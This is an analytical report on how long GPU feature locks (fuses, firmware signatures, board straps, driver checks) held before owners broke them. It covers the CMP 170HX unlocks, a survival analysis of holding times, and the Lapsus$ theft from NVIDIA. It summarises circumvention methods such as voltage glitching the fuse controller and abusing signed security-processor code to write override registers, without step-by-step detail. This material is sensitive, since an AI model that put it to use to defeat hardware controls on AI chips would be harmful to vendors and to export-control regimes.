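On most modern chips, a fuse stores one permanent bit in a small memory array, rather than melting like a wire to cut off a circuit. The array on the RP2350, a cheap control chip, holds 98,304 bits in about 0.078 square millimetres, according to IOActive's *RP2350HackingChallenge* (2025). NVIDIA's GA100, the chip in its A100 data-centre card, has 16,384 fuses. Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU* reports that they cover sections of memory, individual processing units, the PCIe 4.0 and NVLink connections, and video circuits.

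A fuse stores a bit, and how well the lock holds depends on what acts on that bit. If the bit feeds directly into a circuit that switches off a processing unit, changing the firmware won't bring the unit back. But if firmware reads the bit and then switches off the unit, an owner who controls the firmware can ignore the fuse. Some chips also have override registers, which let trusted code supply a value that the chip uses instead of the fused one. A laser cut can't be overridden this way, because the manufacturer has physically severed a connection on the chip.

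A blown fuse cannot be restored, but the manufacturer leaves many fuses blank, and anyone who can operate the circuit that writes fuses can blow those. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes this weakness in AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. AMD had stopped later software from reading a secret stored in the fuses, but the default settings still let that software write to them. The researchers used that write access to extract the secret, from which the processor derives a key used to attest to its identity and firmware.

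### Processing units on cheaper cards

Owners of some Radeon cards could re-enable disabled shaders by installing a different BIOS, until AMD began supplying chips on which this didn't work. A Russian developer, tx12, wrote a program that tried to distinguish hardware locks from software locks on three AMD chips, including the one in the R9 290, according to bit-tech's *Dev releases Radeon R9 Fury CU unlock tool*. "Hardware lock" could mean a fuse or a laser cut. Nobody seems to have re-enabled the shaders on the later R9 290s, but for years few people have had a reason to try.

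AMD's BC-250, a board for cryptocurrency miners, shows the risk of assuming that missing units are permanently disabled. It came with 24 active compute units (groups of shaders). elektricm's *40 CU Unlock* documents a patched driver module that raises the number to 40. The extra units don't work reliably on every board, and owners can turn off the bad ones or go back to 24. AMD had therefore left at least some working units that the driver could turn on.

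There is less evidence about how GeForce cards disable cores. Changing a GTX 680's device ID didn't change its core count, which is consistent with either fuses or a firmware setting. Nobody seems to have restored disabled cores on a recent GeForce, but that doesn't show which of the two disables them.

### Double-precision arithmetic on GeForce

Double-precision arithmetic uses 64 bits for each number instead of the usual 32. Many scientific programs need the extra accuracy but games rarely do, so it is an obvious feature to restrict on gaming cards.

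The Tesla C2050 was about three times as fast at double precision as the GTX 480, the gaming card with the same chip. The GTX 480 that was made to identify itself as a Tesla in March 2011 didn't gain that speed, so the limit was still in place a year after the card's launch. The test doesn't show whether the limit was in a fuse, the firmware or somewhere else.

gnif guessed that fuses kept compute features off on converted cards, but for double precision on the GTX 680 there is a simpler explanation. Its chip has very few double-precision circuits, even in the professional cards that use it. The same is true of most gaming chips NVIDIA has made since, so their slow double precision isn't a feature lock.

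### The slow instruction on the CMP 170HX

NVIDIA announced its CMP cards, a separate line for miners, with the Ethereum limiter. The most powerful, the CMP 170HX, went on sale in September 2021, according to TechPowerUp. It uses the GA100 chip with only 70 of its 128 streaming multiprocessors (SMs, the main processing units) active and 8 or 10 gigabytes of usable memory. An A100 has 108 active SMs and 40 or 80 gigabytes.

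NVIDIA also slowed one instruction, the fused multiply-add, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third in a single step. Scientific and AI programs use it constantly. In niconiconi's *All GB/s without FLOPS*, which includes tests from October 2023, the card reached only 0.39 trillion single-precision operations per second (TFLOPS) with this instruction. TechPowerUp calculates that the card's active circuits should reach 12.63 TFLOPS, so the instruction ran at one thirty-second of full speed.

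niconiconi then changed the benchmark to do the multiplication and the addition separately, and the card reached 6.29 TFLOPS. The review treats this as a second, milder restriction, partly because a diagnostic program had credited the card with 8,960 arithmetic units. TechPowerUp lists 4,480. With that number, about 6.3 TFLOPS is simply full speed for instructions that each do one operation instead of two. In single precision, NVIDIA had apparently slowed the fused instruction and left ordinary addition and multiplication alone.

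The change made some real programs much faster. FluidX3D, which simulates flowing liquids and gases, depends mainly on memory speed, and NVIDIA had left the card's memory fast. The card originally updated 2,276 million simulation points per second. After niconiconi changed two lines of code to avoid the fused instruction, it updated 7,681 million per second, or 90 percent of what an A100 achieves, with the lock still in place.

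Avoiding the fused instruction doesn't work for everyone, because many scientific libraries contain hand-tuned code built around it, and replacing it changes how results are rounded. Double precision also got slower without the instruction, falling from 0.18 to 0.095 TFLOPS, so NVIDIA must have slowed the separate double-precision instructions too.

Another card in the line, the CMP 90HX, shows a similar pattern. In *CMP 90HX for non-FP32 workloads*, lukash reported around the end of 2024 that the card earned 200,000 to 400,000 points a day in Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins. His RTX 3080, which reportedly has the same chip, earned about 7 million. lukash didn't know whether fuses, firmware or the driver caused the gap, and no public fix is known.

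### Software overrides the fuses

The limits on the 170HX held until June 2026, when Jon Pry, a researcher at Arizona State University, published a flaw in signed code that runs on the GA100's Falcon security processor. According to King of Computer Media's *Best-value modded AI card appears! NVIDIA CMP 170HX mining card cracked* (2026), he used the flaw to gain the code's privileges and then write to the chip's override registers. The fuses didn't change, and he didn't need NVIDIA's signing key.

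This attack broke signed firmware by exploiting a mistake in the signed code, which nobody had publicly done on the cards in the previous section. The published results are for the GA100, so they don't show that the RTX 3080's firmware check has failed too.

CMPUnlocker, a free program, made the method available to ordinary owners. An unnamed tester rented eight unlocked cards in July, and the NVIDIA forum thread *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)* reproduces the results.

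| Test on the CMP 170HX | Locked | Locked, without fused multiply-add | After the software unlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single precision (TFLOPS) | 0.39 | 6.29 | 12.6 |
| Double precision (TFLOPS) | 0.18 | 0.095 | 11.6 |
| Half precision (TFLOPS) | 42 | 42 | 163 |
| FluidX3D (million updates per second) | 2,276 | 7,681 | Not tested |

The single-precision result is almost exactly what 70 SMs should deliver, which suggests that the unlock removed the slowdown without adding any SMs. The 94 TFLOPS reported by King of Computer Media must therefore be wrong, and it also doesn't fit the 31-fold gain in the same article. The other two rows slightly overstate the improvement, because the later test multiplied matrices and could use the chip's special circuits for that. Arithmetic on 8-bit integers, which many AI programs use to save memory, stayed restricted. The cards ran it at about a quarter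 of their half-precision speed, while an A100 runs it at twice its half-precision speed.

Claims about memory vary more. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* reports that the 8-gigabyte version was raised to 64 gigabytes and the 10-gigabyte version to 40. The Russian site iXBT claimed 80 for the 10-gigabyte version in *Старенькие майнинговые карты Nvidia CMP 170HX взлетели в цене на порядок* (2026). Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX Prices Surge Past $1,000* warns that many cards are stable only at 32 to 40, because NVIDIA had disabled some of the memory for being faulty. All eight rented cards passed a full check at 64 gigabytes, but whoever rented them out may have picked good ones.

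The software unlock is still a partial break. It came 57 to 59 months after the card went on sale, and for much of that time there was little reason to attempt it. Ethereum mining ended in 2022, and by 2026 the card sold for around $250. The card had become attractive again because AI companies were buying up fast memory. Soon after the unlock, it sold for more than $1,000.

### Blowing more fuses

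In November 2026 a researcher known as Kate reported changing the fuses themselves. iXBT covered her work in *Плата за $8 позволила превратить видеокарту Nvidia с 8 ГБ доступной памяти* (12 November 2026). She used a small circuit board, built around an $8 control chip, to disturb the GPU's power supply during start-up, which made the circuit that controls the fuses accept new settings. The technique is well known, and other researchers have used it to switch on paid features in the AMD-based computers in Tesla cars.

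On the GA100, blowing more fuses could remove restrictions as well as add them. In a hypothetical example, two fuses record the memory size, with 01 meaning 8 gigabytes and 11 meaning 80. A blown fuse, recorded as 1, can't be changed back to 0, but an owner could blow the remaining fuse and turn the 8-gigabyte card into an 80-gigabyte one. In a safer design, each extra blown fuse would make the chip more restricted.

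Kate reported that nine of her ten cards then had 80 gigabytes of working memory and the other had 64. The cards also had 120 to 126 working SMs, compared with 70 when NVIDIA sold them, so NVIDIA had clearly turned off many working circuits. These chips had more than enough working SMs for an A100, although press reports describe the CMP 170HX as a use for faulty A100 chips. Some may have had faults elsewhere, and ten cards are a small sample.

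A converted card reached 85.9 TFLOPS in a half-precision benchmark, compared with about 72.5 for an A100. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* traces headlines that called the converted card faster to this single benchmark, which didn't use the matrix circuits that do most AI computation. Tom's Hardware wrote that Kate's best card had the full feature set, but TechRadar reports that NVLink wasn't fully working and that she hadn't tested error-correcting memory or splitting the GPU among several users. TechRadar's account is more specific and so probably more reliable.

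Kate's result is also provisional, because nobody else appears to have measured a card converted her way. But another researcher independently found the same flaw, which makes her account more believable. She told NVIDIA before publishing, but NVIDIA can't change the design of chips it has already sold.

Her method is harder to copy than CMPUnlocker. Each card needs soldering, individual tuning and 1 to 48 hours of attempts, and a mistake is permanent. Ten thousand cards would take 10,000 to 480,000 hours of attempts, although a company could run many of the $8 boards at once.

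### Chips made for the Chinese market

NVIDIA has also sold AI chips with reduced performance to comply with US export rules. The A800, introduced for China in 2022, was an A100 whose NVLink connection to other GPUs ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. The later H800 was an H100 with a similar cut, while the H20 had much lower arithmetic speed instead. NVIDIA said that buyers couldn't program the A800 to exceed the limit, but it doesn't seem to have explained how it reduced the speed.

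The A800 contains a GA100, which has fuses for NVLink, so NVIDIA could plausibly have fused the limit, though it could also have set it in firmware. Kate's work doesn't show that an owner could restore the missing NVLink speed, since NVLink wasn't fully working on her own cards.

Owners can sometimes get around a slow connection by changing how they divide the work. *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)* describes running GLM-5.2, a language model with 744 billion parameters, on eight rented mining cards whose links to the computer carried only about one gigabyte per second. Giving each card a different group of the model's layers, so that the cards only had to pass along intermediate results, produced about 30 tokens (pieces of words) per second. Splitting every layer across all eight cards produced 3.4 tokens per second, though that run also used slower software settings.

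| Limit | Start | First public break | Held for | Where the limit sits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 480, double precision | March 2010 | None known | At least 12 months | Unknown |
| CMP 90HX, arithmetic | 2021 | None known | At least 3 years | Unknown |
| CMP 170HX, arithmetic and part of the memory | September 2021 | June or July 2026 | 57 to 59 months | Fuse settings that software can override |
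| CMP 170HX, more SMs and memory | September 2021 | November 2026 (provisional) | About 62 months | Fuses |
| A800, NVLink speed | 2022 | None known | Unclear | Not public |

### Editing the chip itself

If a manufacturer has cut a connection, or a fuse feeds directly into a circuit, the owner may have to alter the chip physically to remove the limit. Laboratories can do this with a focused ion beam, a fine beam of charged atoms that can remove material or deposit metal to make a new connection. They first have to open the package and reach the right spot without ruining the circuits around it.

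IOActive's *New Academic Paper* (2025) describes using such a beam to read secrets from one-time memory on a 40-nanometre chip. Reading a bit is easier than rewiring the circuit that uses it, and the GA100 has much finer, 7-nanometre features. If thousands of chips share one secret, an attacker may need to read it only once, but an edit changes only one chip. Engineers only have to find the right connection once, but they still have to open, align and cut every other chip, and they may destroy some of them.

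Nobody seems to have published a price for this kind of edit on a modern GPU. Even at an invented price of $5,000 per chip, editing ten thousand chips would cost $50 million, compared with $80,000 for ten thousand of Kate's control chips, not counting labour. An owner would have no reason to pay for editing if the chip's own fuse-writing circuit could still be made to work after the sale.

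## Comparing holding times across layers

Depth alone doesn't explain how long the 27 locks in this table lasted. If it did, driver locks would have broken first, then straps, then firmware, and fused limits last. "Stored in" is where the setting is held, and "Acted on by" is the part that carries out the refusal. A question mark means the date or place is inferred or rests on weak evidence.

| Lock | Stored in | Acted on by | Start | First partial break | First full break | Held for | Present state |
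|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Driver* | | | | | | | |
| Quadro features, first GeForce | Strap | Driver | Oct 1999 | – | 2001? | 15–26 months | Broken |
| Quadro features, GeForce4 | Strap and chip? | Driver | Feb 2002? | – | By 18 Nov 2002 | Under 10 months | Broken |
| Encoding sessions | Driver | Driver | 2012? | – | By July 2018 | At most about 6 years | Relaxed, patch still maintained |
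| Virtual-machine block | Driver | Driver | Late May 2014 | – | 1 June 2014 | About a week | Withdrawn 2021 |
| vGPU, RTX 2080 | Device ID | Driver | Sept 2018 | – | Early 2021 | 28–31 months | Broken, but closed on newer cards |
| Peer-to-peer, RTX 4090 | Driver | Driver | Oct 2022 | – | Apr 2024 | 18 months | Kept, but the patch works |
| Mining limiter, version 1 | Driver and card? | Driver | 25 Feb 2021 | – | 15 Mar 2021 | 18 days | Withdrawn 2022 |
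| Mining limiter, version 2 | Driver and card? | Driver | May 2021 | 15 Aug 2021 | 7 May 2022 | 11–13 weeks | Withdrawn 2022 |
| Mining limiter, version 3 | Driver and card? | Driver | Jan 2022? | 17 May 2022 | None known | Under 20 weeks | Withdrawn 2022 |
| *Strap* | | | | | | | |
| Quadro identity, first GeForce | Resistors | Driver | Oct 1999 | – | By 2001? | At most 15–26 months | Broken |
| Pipelines, GeForce 6800 | Video BIOS, on some cards | Chip | Apr 2004 | By Oct 2004 | None known | Under 6 months | Partly broken |
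| Tesla identity, GTX 480 | Stored strap setting | Driver | Mar 2010 | – | Mar 2011 | 12 months | Broken |
| GRID identity, GTX 680 | Resistors | Driver | Mar 2012 | – | Mar 2013 | 12 months | Broken |
| Quadro identity, GTX 690 | Resistors | Driver | May 2012 | – | Mar 2013 | 10 months | Broken |
| Quadro identity, GTX 750 Ti | Fuses? | Driver | Feb 2014 | None known | None known | At least 32 months | Unbroken in 2016 |
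| *Firmware* | | | | | | | |
| Shaders, HD 6950 | Video BIOS | Video BIOS | Dec 2010 | – | 26 Dec 2010 | 12 days | Broken |
| Shaders, R9 290 | Video BIOS | Video BIOS | Nov 2013 | By 22 Nov 2013 | None known | Under 3 weeks | Closed on later chips |
| Shaders, RX 460 | Video BIOS | Video BIOS | Aug 2016 | – | Dec 2016 | 4 months | Broken on older drivers |
| Modified BIOS, GTX 970 and 980 | BIOS signature | NVFlash on the host? | Sept 2014 | – | By June 2016 | At most 21 months | Closed on newer cards |
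| Another board's BIOS, RTX 20 series | Board number | NVFlash on the host | Sept 2018 | – | Oct 2018? | A few weeks | Broken |
| Another board's BIOS, RTX 4090 | Board number | NVFlash on the host | Oct 2022 | – | Aug 2023 | 10 months | Broken |
| Modified BIOS, RTX 3080 | BIOS signature | Chip | Sept 2020 | None known | None known | At least 35 months, probably 6 years | Unbroken |
| *Silicon, or unknown* | | | | | | | |
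| Double precision, GTX 480 | Unknown | Unknown | Mar 2010 | None known | None known | At least 12 months | Unbroken in 2011 |
| Arithmetic, CMP 90HX | Unknown | Unknown | 2021 | None known | None known | At least 3 years | Unbroken |
| Arithmetic and memory, CMP 170HX | Fuses | Chip, but software can override | Sept 2021 | June or July 2026 | None known | 57–59 months | Partly broken |
| More SMs and memory, CMP 170HX | Fuses | Chip | Sept 2021 | – | Nov 2026? | 62 months | Broken, on one person's evidence |
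| NVLink speed, A800 | Not public | Not public | 2022 | None known | None known | Unclear | Unknown |

Leaving out the A800, at least 14 of the 26 locks broke within about a year. Four have no known public break.

Driver locks held for between a week and about six years, with a median of under 10 months. Straps held for between under 6 months and at least 32 months, with a median of 12 months. Firmware locks held for between 12 days and probably six years, with a median of 4 months. A median for silicon wouldn't be meaningful, because both silicon breaks were on the same card and nobody has shown which layer enforces the GTX 480 and CMP 90HX limits.

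The driver median is also sensitive to how the mining limiter is counted. The limiter accounts for three of the nine entries, all short. Counting it once, at 18 days, raises the median to between 15 and 18 months.

### What to do with the unbroken locks

Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) calls these cases right-censored because the time observed so far is shorter than the true time, which is still unknown. The holding time for the RTX 3080's signature check is right-censored, while the encoding cap's is left-censored because the patch was already in use when we first found it, so six years is a maximum.

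The average holding time for firmware locks depends heavily on whether we include the RTX 3080, whose lock is unbroken. The other six locks held for about 6 months on average, and none lasted two years. Including the RTX 3080 raises the average to about 10 months if we count only the 35 months up to the failed attempt, or about 16 if the lock has held for six years. Either way, one of the seven locks lasted more than two years.

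In that example the unbroken lock is also the longest, so we can find the median by sorting the list. Sorting fails when observation of a lock stops partway through, while others are still holding. The usual remedy is the Kaplan–Meier survival curve, which researchers outside medicine also use to time other events, according to *An Introduction to Survival Statistics*. The curve starts at 100 percent and drops at each break:

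*S*(after the break) = *S*(before the break) × (1 − *d*/*n*)

Here *S* is the estimated share of locks still holding, *d* is the number that break at that moment, and *n* is the number still under observation just before it. An unbroken lock counts in *n* as long as there is evidence about it, then drops out without lowering the curve.

The nine driver locks show the effect if only full breaks count. Nobody is known to have fully broken version 3 of the limiter before Ethereum mining ended, so its record ends after 257 days (8.4 months).

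| What happened | Months | Locks still under observation | Share still holding afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual-machine block breaks | 0.2 | 9 | 89% |
| Limiter version 1 breaks | 0.6 | 8 | 78% |
| Limiter version 3 drops out | 8.4 | 7 | 78% |
| GeForce4 check breaks | 9.5 at most | 6 | 65% |
| Limiter version 2 breaks | 11.2–11.7 | 5 | 52% |
| Peer-to-peer or first Quadro check breaks | 15–18 | 4 | 39% |

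The median is the time at which the curve first falls to 50 percent or below, here 15 to 18 months. Dropping version 3, one of the nine locks, or counting it as broken on the day mining ended would wrongly lower the median to just under 12 months.

The end of the curve needs more caution. *Online tutorial on survival analysis for biomarker discovery* warns that people easily read too much into the steps as the number of subjects shrinks. A curve for the silicon group would stay at 100 percent for more than four and a half years and then fall to 50 percent in one step, but only two limits were left by then, both on the CMP 170HX.

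### Did deeper layers hold longer?

Clark and colleagues describe the logrank test, a standard way to compare such groups. At each break, the test calculates how many breaks would be expected in each group if all were equally durable, then compares the totals with the actual counts. Using the middle of each range and the upper end of each "at most" date, driver locks had 9 breaks against about 8.1 expected, straps had 5 against 6.3, and firmware had 6 against 5.6. These differences are far too small to distinguish from chance. For groups with a natural order, Clark and colleagues also recommend looking for a trend, but these three layers show hardly any, because both the shallowest and the deepest broke slightly faster than expected.

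Some individual locks fall far outside this order. An ordinary driver check kept vGPU off the RTX 2080 for more than two years. Version 2 of the mining limiter was completely broken within 51 weeks, although NVIDIA had advertised the original as tied to hardware. Before the launch, Smith and Cutress (2021) had warned in *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* that miners would only need to hack one driver to free every card. AMD's firmware lock on the HD 6950 lasted 12 days, while a lock that relied on two resistors on the GTX 690 lasted ten months.

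The layers are hard to compare partly because "firmware" covers very different designs. In the AMD cases, the chip did not check a signature on the BIOS file. In three other cases, NVIDIA's update tool, running on the owner's computer, controlled whether the update was allowed. Only two cases have evidence suggesting that an owner had to get past the chip itself: the signature check on the RTX 3080 and the fused limits on the CMP 170HX. The signature check held for at least 35 months, and probably six years, while the fused limits held for 57 months. Of the other locks that broke, only the encoding cap may have lasted as long.

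That looks like a better dividing line than the four layers, but it comes from choosing the groups after seeing the results. The mining limiter also doesn't quite fit. The card checked that the limiter's driver had a genuine signature, but this didn't help when NVIDIA signed the wrong driver.

### The Quadro features, from resistors to fuses

The fairest comparison is between successive versions of the Quadro lock, because NVIDIA was always the vendor and owners always wanted to avoid paying for a professional card.

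The first GeForce's lock, in which a resistor set the identity and the driver acted on it, lasted 15 to 26 months. NVIDIA then made the GeForce4 harder to disguise, but the improved lock lasted less than ten months after the chip's release in February 2002. A post on SimplyMaya, a forum for 3D artists, shows that owners had both the new SoftQuadro scripts and a counter to the extra protection by 18 November. A later version of the chip may have held longer, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one owner's question. In *geforce4 ti4200 agp8x turnig quadro*, he said he knew two other chips in the family could become Quadros and asked whether his could too.

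On the Kepler cards of 2012, the resistor-based lock held for 10 to 12 months. Starting with Maxwell in 2014, Nvidia may have moved the card's identity into fuses, and the only documented attempt to change it with resistors failed.

In early 2021 a user called bayx, posting in gnif's thread, had a virtual machine present his card as a Quadro RTX 4000. SolidWorks, a program for designing mechanical parts, still greyed out full-scene anti-aliasing, a setting that smooths edges across the whole picture. He gave up, then reported two weeks later that he had got it working by using a real Quadro card.

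A week later, krutav, another user in the thread, reported that the new vGPU tool did unlock the SolidWorks setting on his GTX 1080, a card that had been on sale for 57 months. But the card still worked poorly as a Quadro. Every benchmark that used OpenGL crashed, and because he had no vGPU licence, NVIDIA's software severely reduced the frame rate after 10 to 20 minutes.

The locks held for 15 to 26 months, under 10 months, 10 to 12 months, and 57 months for a partial break. The 57-month interval is much longer, but it doesn't show that fuses made the identity harder to change. The driver still decided whether to enable the feature, and the tool gave it a false identity in software without altering any fuses. The locked features also changed over time, from smooth lines to extra monitors to a SolidWorks setting, so the intervals are not strictly comparable.

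### How far the evidence reaches

The seven firmware locks give only a rough estimate of the median holding time. If they were a random sample, the chance that all seven fell on the same side of the true median would be 2 × (1/2)⁷, or 1.6 percent. Leaving out the shortest and longest times would raise the chance of missing the median to 12.5 percent. A conventional 95 percent interval therefore has to cover the whole range, from 12 days to probably six years.

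The locks compared here also aren't a random sample, because people write about locks that break but rarely report that one is still working. The missing cases could overturn the comparison. If seven more firmware locks had each held for five years without anyone reporting it, the firmware median would rise from four months to five years.

Public dates can overstate how long a lock held, because someone may have broken it privately first. Before the vGPU tool appeared, someone in gnif's thread had claimed to have a working modified vGPU driver, and krutav recalled that that person had refused to release it. If the claim was true, that lock failed before its public date. Some entries also overlap. The first GeForce's Quadro lock appears under both driver and strap, and the CMP 170HX appears twice.

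The locks also differ in vendor and date, so the enforcement layer alone may not explain how long they held. AMD made all three locks in an unsigned BIOS, and NVIDIA made every other lock in the table. The strap breaks had ended by 2013, and the fused cards went on sale in 2021. Nikolajchuk, who wrote SoftQuadro, said in TechPowerUp's *Alex 'Unwinder' / RivaTuner Review* that vendors "never make the same mistake twice" and that newer locks had made software conversions nearly impossible. If he was right, some of the apparent strength of deeper layers comes from vendors learning over time.

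Demand varied even more. Smith estimated that an unthrottled RTX 3060 earned about $5 a day, so miners had a reason to attack the limiter at once. krutav got vGPU running within days of the tool's release, then wrote that he would never use it because his programs already ran on a GTX 1060. Demand could also come from the seller's side. Nikolajchuk recalled that one of ATI's partners contacted him about unlocking the Radeon 9500, and he guessed that it wanted a leak to boost sales, but another modder published first, in January 2003.

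Finally, vendors sometimes relax a lock before anyone has tried hard to break it. The survival curve assumes that a lock which drops out was as likely to break later as the ones that remain, which Clark and colleagues call non-informative censoring. The end of Ethereum mining roughly meets this condition, because its timing had nothing to do with miners' progress against version 3. A vendor's decision often doesn't, because the vendor might drop a lock that is about to fail or one that few people care about. NVIDIA raised the encoding limit from two sessions to three in June 2020, as TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Silently Increases GeForce NVENC Concurrent Sessions Limit to 3* (2020) reported. The patch was already public by then, so the increase doesn't distort the patch's date, but an earlier increase might have removed the reason to write it.

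### Two other ways of dating the locks

Counting only full breaks is stricter. The GeForce 6800 and R9 290 then count as unbroken, because only some cards could be unlocked.

Holding time can also be measured from the oldest card that a break opened and that we can date. For vGPU, that card is the GTX 1080, and the interval grows to 57 months. For peer-to-peer access, it is the RTX 3090, and the interval grows from 18 months to 43. The interval for the RTX 4090's restriction on other boards' BIOS files becomes 35 months, because the same tools also worked on the RTX 3080.

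| Layer | Median to first break of any kind | Median to first full break | Median from the oldest card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Under 10 months | 15–18 months | Under 10 months |
| Strap | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Firmware | 4 months | 10 months | 4 months |
| Silicon | Too few cases | Too few cases | Too few cases |

The oldest-card rule doesn't change the medians because it only lengthens locks that were already in the upper half of their group. The ranking of drivers and straps depends on which of the three rules is used, so there is no good reason to call either stronger. Firmware has the shortest median under all three rules, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a lock gets stronger just by moving from the driver to the card.

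The holding times on the RTX 3080 and CMP 170HX are long whichever rule is used. But these are only two cards, and for most of those years few people had much reason to attack either lock.

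## Who broke the locks and how AI-chip owners differ

Most of the people who broke these locks owned a card or two and stood to save a few hundred dollars. A company with thousands of restricted AI chips would have far more to gain, so we need to know how much the time a lock held depended on who was trying to break it.

Of the 27 locks compared above, 22 have a known public break. The table sorts these 22 by who made the first break, partial or full. The sorting takes some judgement, since a hobbyist may also write software for a living.

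| Who | Locks they broke first | How long those locks held | Could others copy the break? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists and researchers | 16 | 12 days to more than 5 years | In software for 12 locks; the other 4 needed work on each card |
| Independent developers | 3 | About a week to 18 months | Yes, in software |
| Mining-software developers | 2 | 11 to 20 weeks | Yes, by running their programs |
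| The vendor | 1 | 18 days | Yes, by downloading the driver |
| Thieves | None known | – | – |

Hobbyists broke locks to get professional features without paying the professional price, to gain speed, or to be credited as the first to do it. They worked in their spare time and usually published what they found, which is why we can date their breaks. The two researchers who unlocked the CMP 170HX had more specialised skills, but they also published their findings.

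The independent developers each needed a locked feature for their own work. Alex Williamson worked on Linux virtualization, George Hotz's company sold computers with several GPUs, and the programmer who turned a GTX 480 into a Tesla was trying to speed up a physics simulation. All three already knew the software around the lock well.

Mining-software developers had the most direct financial motive, because miners choose the program that earns them the most. NiceHash had reached about 70 percent of full speed in August 2021 and announced a full unlock in 2022, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022). The company didn't explain how it recovered the remaining speed. Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* presumed that NiceHash wanted to make the lock harder for NVIDIA to repair.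 Miners could run the program without knowing how it worked. NiceHash's management service went down briefly the day after the announcement, possibly because of the extra traffic, The Block reported.

The 11 to 20 weeks in the table are weak evidence of how fast such developers work, because both locks came from one vendor and restricted the same thing.

NVIDIA accidentally broke version 1 of its mining limiter with a signature that only it could have made. No thieves are known to have broken any of these locks, but one group stole the limiter's code.

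### The Lapsus$ theft

On 23 February 2022 NVIDIA discovered that intruders had broken into its systems. Its email and developer tools had suffered outages over two days, according to The Daily Swig's *Nvidia hackers allegedly attempting to blackmail company into open-sourcing GPU drivers* (2022). The group Lapsus$ claimed responsibility. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), by a US panel of government and industry experts, describes a loose group with eight to ten known members, mainly in Britain and Brazil. Some were juveniles, and the board saw no evidence of a link to any state. Lapsus$ and similar groups often got into companies by tricking staff, buying stolen passwords or paying insiders, and investigators didn't see them use any previously unknown software flaws.

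The group said it had taken a terabyte of data. NVIDIA confirmed only that the intruders had employee credentials and some proprietary information. Around 28 February, the first large release unpacked to 75 gigabytes and more than 400,000 files, mostly source code, according to TechPowerUp's *Hackers Threaten to Release NVIDIA GPU Drivers Code, Firmware, and Hash Rate* (2022). SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Hacked* reported that the files included source code for the gaming and data-centre drivers, internal documentation, simulation tools and configuration files for two chip generations NVIDIA hadn't yet launched. The board puts the total release at about 150 gigabytes, so most of the claimed terabyte apparently stayed private.

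Arghire reported for SecurityWeek that the intruders also took the email addresses and password hashes (scrambled passwords) of roughly 71,300 employees, along with two certificates for signing Windows software. The certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted them for drivers, and criminals later used them to sign malware. The chip uses a different key to check firmware, and there is no sign that the group got it. If the group had published that key, owners could have loaded BIOS files they had made themselves, which nobody is known to have done on an RTX 3080.

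The group's demands kept changing. It first asked for money, according to SemiAnalysis. Then, in a message reproduced by the security company Sophos, it said it had decided to help miners and gamers. It told NVIDIA to remove the limiter from the firmware of every RTX 30 card, or it would leak a folder of hardware files. The folder supposedly held Verilog, the code that describes a chip's circuits, and details of the Falcon processor that checks firmware signatures. By 3 March the group also wanted NVIDIA to make its drivers open source permanently, and gave it until the next day. The group also claimed that NVIDIA had hacked it back and encrypted the stolen files, but said it had a backup.

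NVIDIA kept the limiter until that October. It did publish part of its Linux driver later in 2022, but it had presumably started preparing the release long before the theft.

Lapsus$ also tried to sell what it called a full bypass of the limiter. SemiAnalysis wrote that the group had used the stolen source code to build a driver without the limiter, offered it for $10, and then raised the price to $1 million. No outsider appears to have tested that driver. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the group also wanted a share of the buyer's proceeds, and it is unknown whether anyone paid. The FBI told the board that it wasn't aware of Lapsus$ selling any stolen data.

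A London court later found a 17-year-old member guilty over the hacks of NVIDIA and the phone company BT/EE, according to the BBC's *Lapsus$: GTA 6 hacker handed indefinite hospital order*. The BBC also mentions an unpaid $4 million ransom demand, whose target was probably BT/EE, because the board links a demand of that size to a telecommunications company.

### Whether the stolen code helped miners

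NiceHash announced its full unlock 73 days after NVIDIA discovered the theft, and other developers followed within a week. TweakTown's *NVIDIA LHR crypto mining gimp has been unlocked, for Linux at least* called the timing suspicious and raised the possibility that the developers were talking to each other or that NVIDIA had helped them. Sims's *Nvidia attackers threaten to leak mining-limiter bypass algorithm* had already suggested that the theft might give miners the bypass they wanted.

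No published evidence connects the stolen code to any of the unlocks, although the timing fits. NBMiner and NiceHash were making progress without it, having recovered part of the lost speed six months before the theft. Rivals may have then copied NiceHash, which would explain the cluster of unlocks in May. NiceHash's program also did nothing at first for version 3, although NVIDIA was already selling version 3 cards at the time of the theft. This is weak evidence that NiceHash didn't have the limiter's source code, since a developer who had it might have unlocked both versions at once, but version 3 may also have needed more work.

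We therefore still credit NiceHash with the full break of version 2. If the theft did help, the 49 to 51 weeks before that break partly reflect the security of NVIDIA's office network. Whether it helped doesn't change our finding on the partial break in August 2021.

Designers of AI-chip controls should assume that attackers will eventually read the source code. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. A signature check can meet that standard, but the mining limiter probably couldn't, because it recognised mining from patterns in how a program used the card, and someone who knew those patterns could try to avoid them.

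If a signature check is well designed, attackers have reason to steal the vendor's private key. The board asked how companies could expect to withstand attacks by states if a loose group that included juveniles could break into well-funded companies so easily.

### What a break is worth

We can estimate the money at stake for both kinds of owner. For mining, we use Smith's early-2021 figure of about $5 a day for an unthrottled RTX 3060. We assume that his figure is for a card running at 45 to 50 MH/s, that income is proportional to hash rate, and that the extra electricity and fees are negligible. If the limiter holds the card at 25 MH/s and a break raises it to *s* MH/s, the daily gain is $5 × (*s* − 25) / *s*.

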